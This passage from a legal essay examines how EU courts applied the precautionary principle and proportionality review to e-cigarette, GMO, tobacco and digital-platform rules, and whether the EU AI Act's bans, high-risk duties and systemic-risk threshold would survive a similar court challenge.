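Although *Kanavape* concerned an e-cigarette, the Court did not cite Pillbox in its passage on precaution. It relied on *Commission v France* (2010), another case about a Member State's restrictions on goods, probably because the burden of proof differs for national and EU lawmakers. A Member State that blocks goods lawfully made elsewhere in the EU must justify this exception to free movement with evidence. When the EU legislature sets rules for the whole market, the challenger has to show a manifest error. The same evidence could therefore be enough to support an EU law but too little to support a national ban.

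A Member State has even less freedom to act if the EU has already authorised the product. In the CJEU's *Fidenato and Others* (2017), Italy had prosecuted farmers for growing a genetically modified maize that the Commission had authorised in 1998. The Italian government asked the Commission for emergency measures in April 2013 and imposed its own ban in July. In September, the European Food Safety Authority found no new scientific evidence to justify the ban.

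In *Fidenato*, the Court held that the Commission had no duty to grant a request for emergency measures unless a serious risk was evident. *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends* (Corcione, 2018) reports that the Court also ruled out emergency bans by Member States based on the precautionary principle in EU food law. *Now you see me, now you don't* (GAVC Law, 2017) attributes this result to pre-emption, meaning that EU authorisation had already limited what Member States could do alone. *Fidenato* therefore concerns who may act, and it does not weaken precaution when the EU legislature acts.

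By the standard in *Kanavape*, the extinction argument is harder to judge than the argument about nicotine. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Opponents of a Californian AI safety bill called such fears "speculative fiction". Disagreement about whether a risk exists does not rule out precaution, because the Court's formula covers uncertainty about a risk's "existence or extent". But a survey of opinions is not a risk assessment, and a lawmaker would have a much stronger case if they could identify how a system could cause harm and cite tests showing how far current systems are capable of it.

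### Must the rules change as the science does?

If lawmakers may act before the evidence is complete, it seems fair that they should review their decision later. Under the EU's general food law regulation, precautionary measures are provisional, and the authorities must review them "within a reasonable period of time". In Pillbox, the Court did not impose any such duty on Article 20 of the Tobacco Products Directive, but Article 28 of the directive required the Commission to report within five years of May 2016 and to identify anything that needed changing in the light of scientific developments.

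Companies can do little to enforce a review of this kind. Swedish Match, which makes the oral tobacco snus, challenged the same 2014 directive's ban on its product. It relied on scientific evidence that had appeared after the directive was adopted, according to *Swedish Match 2018*, a case review in *Legal Issues of Economic Integration*. The Court upheld the ban in 2018, rejecting arguments based on proportionality, subsidiarity and the Charter, as Delhomme records in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use*. Swedish Match complained that the judges had carried out only a "limited review" and said that removing the ban was now essentially a political matter. Its description of the Court's approach seems right, although the company had an interest in playing down its defeat.

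The evidence on e-cigarettes has changed since 2014, when the WHO could not conclude whether they help people quit smoking. In January 2025, the Cochrane review of trials found high-certainty evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. That supports part of what Pillbox argued and strengthens the case for reconsidering the nicotine limit. The European school survey ESPAD recorded more vaping among 15- and 16-year-olds in 2024 than in 2019. This gives lawmakers a reason to keep the advertising ban and perhaps to restrict flavours, though it does not prove that vaping leads to smoking.

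A serious review could therefore loosen some of the rules and tighten others. Neither finding would make Article 20 invalid, because a challenger would still have to show that the legislature's choice was manifestly wrong. A manufacturer with good new evidence would probably do better to take it to the Commission, which can propose an amendment, than to a court.

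## Would the EU's AI rules pass the test that the e-cigarette rules passed?

Most of the EU's AI rules would probably pass, but no EU court appears to have ruled on the validity of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Only Druzin and colleagues seem to have relied on Pillbox in writing about AI, and their argument is based on international law and does not address the AI Act. Any comparison between the e-cigarette rules and the Act is therefore an analogy.

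The lack of a ruling is not surprising, because a company can rarely challenge a general EU law directly. It usually has to wait for a national dispute, as Pillbox did, or for a decision that applies the law to it. Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, after the Commission designated its shop as a "very large online platform". It asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation on the ground that the law behind it was unlawful. The AI Act lets the Commission designate AI models in a similar way, so the first serious challenge to that law may well follow a designation too.

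### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act regulates most AI systems according to what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. "High-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assessing credit, are legal but must meet strict requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, and it sets extra duties for the most capable ones.

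The legislature changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026 through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament approved on 16 June (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing lists the current dates. Eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, though the Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026. The Omnibus added a ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

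One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first standards until October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and the EU has only postponed them.

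In Pillbox, the Court let the legislature set a general framework and leave technical details for later. That helps the AI Act, but without standards, a company would have to work out for itself what counts as adequate human oversight, for example. The postponement weakens an objection based on legal certainty, but it also helps a challenger, because lawmakers who can wait until 2028 will find it harder to argue that the danger is pressing.

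### Common rules for a new technology

Like Article 20 of the Tobacco Products Directive, the AI Act is a harmonisation measure under Article 114 TFEU. It also relies on Article 16 TFEU, which covers data protection (Gulotta, 2026, *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*). Harmonisation was easier to justify for e-cigarettes, because national rules already ranged from none to a complete ban. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it was mostly worried about AI laws that national governments might pass later. The Court allows the EU to use Article 114 to prevent future obstacles to trade if they are likely to emerge. It was reasonable to expect such obstacles for software that companies sell across the EU.

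In Pillbox, the novelty of e-cigarettes justified the EU legislature in treating them differently from tobacco. A company that sells recruitment software could complain, much as Pillbox did, that a human recruiter may be just as biased but does not have to keep logs or write a risk-management plan. The Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The Court would probably accept this as a relevant difference without asking whether people or machines discriminate more.

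But novelty is a better argument for some parts of the Act than for others. Banks have used statistical credit scoring for decades, and regulators know a good deal about it. The most capable general-purpose models are much closer to e-cigarettes in 2014, because they are new, they have spread quickly, and experts disagree about what effects they will have.

### What the experts knew

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of scientists chaired by Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, is the nearest equivalent to the WHO report in Pillbox. Its second edition, published in February 2026, finds good evidence of some harms, such as the use of AI for fraud and fake intimate images. Its findings on biological weapons are less certain. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.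 The report also says that experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI systems. The WHO report had a similar mix of firm findings and open questions.

Parliament voted for the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the scientists published their interim report. Like the WHO report, the interim report came too late to show that the legislature had studied the evidence before acting.

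The scientists' report is about general-purpose AI, so it offers much less support for rules on exam scoring or credit checks, the categories critics have focused on. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argued in a 2023 article that the Commission had defined the Act's risk classes by reference to rights and with too little empirical evidence. Martin Ebers, a law professor, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a risk-based law should weigh risks against benefits and rely on evidence of how likely and severe the harm is, whereas the AI Act mostly sorts whole areas of use into fixed categories.

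This criticism seems largely right about how the Act was made. Some of the harms are well documented, though. The Dutch tax authority, for example, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, using a risk-scoring algorithm as part of its checks. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses as evidence accumulates, with advice from a scientific panel.

A challenger who used Ebers's argument in court would need to show that classing recruitment software as high-risk was plainly wrong, and showing that the evidence for it was thin would not be enough. The criticism would be stronger if the EU institutions defended the risk classes with the precautionary principle, because the Commission itself said in its 2000 paper that a scientific evaluation should come before any use of the principle.

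### How heavy are the duties?

Like Article 20, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI emerged from negotiations between Parliament and the Council. The European Parliament's briefing lists it among their changes to the 2021 proposal. The Commission's impact assessment accompanied that proposal, so it cannot have covered the duties lawmakers added later.

Under *Afton Chemical*, this omission does not make the chapter unlawful. Advocate General Kokott also argued that the Commission had studied a stricter plan than the one lawmakers adopted. That argument would not work here, because lawmakers made the proposal stricter for general-purpose models. The institutions would have to rely more on the hearings and expert advice they gathered during the negotiations.

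The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. Unlike an e-cigarette company, it faces no fixed waiting period, but its continuing duties are heavier because it must investigate dangers and act on them as well as report what is in the product.

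Computing power is a crude measure of a model's danger, just as the nicotine concentration in an e-liquid is a crude measure of how much nicotine reaches the blood. But a provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can try to persuade the Commission that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can adjust the threshold. Article 20 gave e-cigarette makers no comparable way to argue for an exception to the 20 mg/ml limit, so the AI threshold should be easier to defend.

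High-risk systems carry more duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In most cases, though, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system. Gulotta thinks this relies far too heavily on self-assessment. But a court reviewing the burden on companies would count self-assessment in the Act's favour, as the court in Pillbox did with the lack of an authorisation regime.

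The bans are the most burdensome part of the EU's AI rules. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Pillbox could keep selling e-cigarettes, whereas a firm whose only product was a database of scraped faces would go out of business. Even so, the Court has upheld complete bans on menthol cigarettes and oral tobacco under the same tobacco directive, so closing a market is not in itself manifestly inappropriate. Most of the AI bans are also narrower, because they prohibit particular uses of a technology without taking it off the market.

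Opponents of such rules sometimes appeal to an "innovation principle". European business groups promoted it in the 2010s as a requirement that lawmakers consider the effect on innovation when they regulate. In 2019, Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, applied the idea to AI. They argued that most innovations bring large benefits and manageable risks, so governments should usually let a technology develop and deal with problems as they arise.

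That is a serious policy argument, especially for AI used in medicine or research, where delay also causes deaths. However, it assumes people can repair the damage afterwards, which may be true of a poor product recommendation but not of a pandemic. It also has little legal force of its own, because the EU treaties contain no innovation principle and proportionality already requires the legislature to consider the burdens a law imposes. Pillbox raised innovation in its case but lost on that point for lack of evidence. An AI company would need figures showing which products the Act had delayed or prevented.

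### Health or fundamental rights?

The hardest part of the analogy is what the two laws protect. In Pillbox, the Court applied the precautionary principle to a health risk. The AI Act also protects health and safety, but much of it is about discrimination, privacy, dignity and democracy. Article 114(3) TFEU, one of the provisions the Court relied on, requires a high level of protection for health, safety, the environment and consumers, but doesn't mention fundamental rights.

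Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that the difference is not only in the wording, because EU digital law has moved from science-based precaution to measuring risk against constitutional values. In older fields, public authorities and their scientists assessed risks they could quantify, such as micrograms of a pollutant per cubic metre of air. In digital law, companies assess much of the risk themselves, there is no agreed unit for harm to a fundamental right, and the usual response is continuous mitigation instead of a ban. They see elements of the precautionary principle in the AI Act's bans and its threshold for systemic risk, but say that EU digital laws of the past decade do not formally invoke it.

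Their contrast is a little too sharp. E-cigarette makers also have to supply the toxicology data on their own products, and whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack can be tested empirically. But they are right that much of the uncertainty about AI is different. More research could show how much nicotine the body absorbs from vapour, but it could not settle whether emotion recognition at work offends a worker's dignity, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that. Precaution deals with missing knowledge, so it is of little help in disputes about values.

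The precautionary principle therefore fits AI in surgical robots, AI in critical infrastructure and models that might help someone make a weapon quite well, but it fits hiring software badly. The AI Act does not use the term "precautionary principle", though this matters less than it might seem, since the Court in Pillbox derived the legislature's duty from the Treaty and the Charter.

Two later documents do name the precautionary principle. The Safety and Security chapter of the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, recognises the importance of precaution for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Signatories are supposed to look ahead by considering how quickly models are improving and spreading. In its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the Commission relied on precaution to interpret "significant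 harm" broadly enough to include indirect and systemic effects. Gulotta reports that this was the first time the Commission had referred to the principle in relation to AI.

Oddly, the Commission supported a rule about manipulating people's decisions by citing Article 191(2) TFEU, which concerns environmental policy. Neither the guidelines nor the Code can bind a court, but they show that officials now think precaution can cover more than physical harm.

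Gulotta would like the EU to go much further. She argues that precaution is the best legal tool for protecting fundamental rights against AI, because courts can usually act only after the damage is done. She accepts that it might slow innovation. One of her examples is deepfakes on platforms that children use, where nobody yet knows the full psychological effects. This example is close to Pillbox because children's mental health is a matter of health as well as rights. The new ban on nudification apps covers part of what she wants.

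The strongest version of Gulotta's proposal would prohibit using a technology that could seriously undermine fundamental rights until scientists are certain it is safe. Pillbox supports this no better than it supports the similar proposal by Druzin and colleagues. Gulotta also notes that in EU case law the amount of uncertainty needed to justify precaution can vary with the right at stake, which would give lawmakers more room to act when the possible harm is grave.

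### The Amazon ruling

The health objection would matter less if the EU courts reviewed digital laws lightly even without relying on the precautionary principle. The General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) suggests that they do. The DSA imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess systemic risks, pay for independent audits, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish a database of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. Amazon argued that online marketplaces do not create systemic risks and that the duties violated its Charter rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

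The court agreed that the duties interfered with that freedom, then applied the "manifestly inappropriate" test. It cited *British American Tobacco* and the menthol ruling that the Court of Justice issued on the same day as Pillbox. It also cited *Neptune Distribution*, the mineral-water case from which Pillbox took its formula on precaution, but only to show that the legislature has broad discretion in consumer protection because of the kind of choices involved. It did not mention Pillbox or the precautionary principle.

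Amazon's arguments failed in much the same way as Pillbox's. Any underestimate of the costs in the Commission's impact assessment made no difference. Amazon gave no evidence for its claim that dangerous products spread no faster on large platforms. The legislature could regulate online marketplaces more strictly than ordinary shops, which would also help it against the recruitment-software company. Even if Amazon had policed its site well so far, the platform could still expose many people to illegal content in future. An AI developer that relied on its good safety record would probably fail for the same reason.

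The General Court was more lenient towards the legislature about milder alternatives than the Court of Justice had been in Pillbox. It held that "the mere fact" that less restrictive measures were available could not establish a violation of business freedom. It also examined Amazon's alternatives and found them less effective. But if the first statement is correct, the necessity test places very little constraint on laws of this kind.

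Lawyers disagree about what the judgment says about systemic risk, a term the AI Act also uses. Amazon used the term as it is used in banking, where one bank's failure can spread to others, and argued that marketplaces are not connected in that way. The court replied that the DSA concerns risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, welcomes this as a break with financial regulation. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, thinks the break is smaller because the court still approved the basic method of financial supervision, in which the law identifies the actors that could do the most damage, gives them extra duties before any harm occurs, and leaves the institutions broad discretion.

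Stanescu's reading is more useful for the AI Act, which treats the most capable models in the same way. But the DSA counts users a platform has already reached, whereas an AI model can cross the computing threshold before it has any customers. The AI rules depend more on prediction, so the legislature might need to rely on precaution for them after all, at least for risks to health and safety.

An AI company would have a better chance if it relied on a right other than business freedom. Amazon also complained that the DSA forced it to disclose confidential information, which the General Court treated as a matter of private life under Article 7 of the Charter. For this claim, the court asked whether the interference was limited to what was "strictly necessary" and whether another measure could achieve the aim equally well. Amazon still lost, partly because the database covered only a limited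 part of its business and left out the most sensitive information. A developer that had to reveal valuable details of how it trains its models might do better, though the AI Act requires the authorities to keep such information confidential.

Amazon has appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The appeal can concern only points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *DSA* (2025). The Court of Justice could therefore correct the General Court's very weak version of the necessity test, but it will not reassess the evidence about Amazon's shop.
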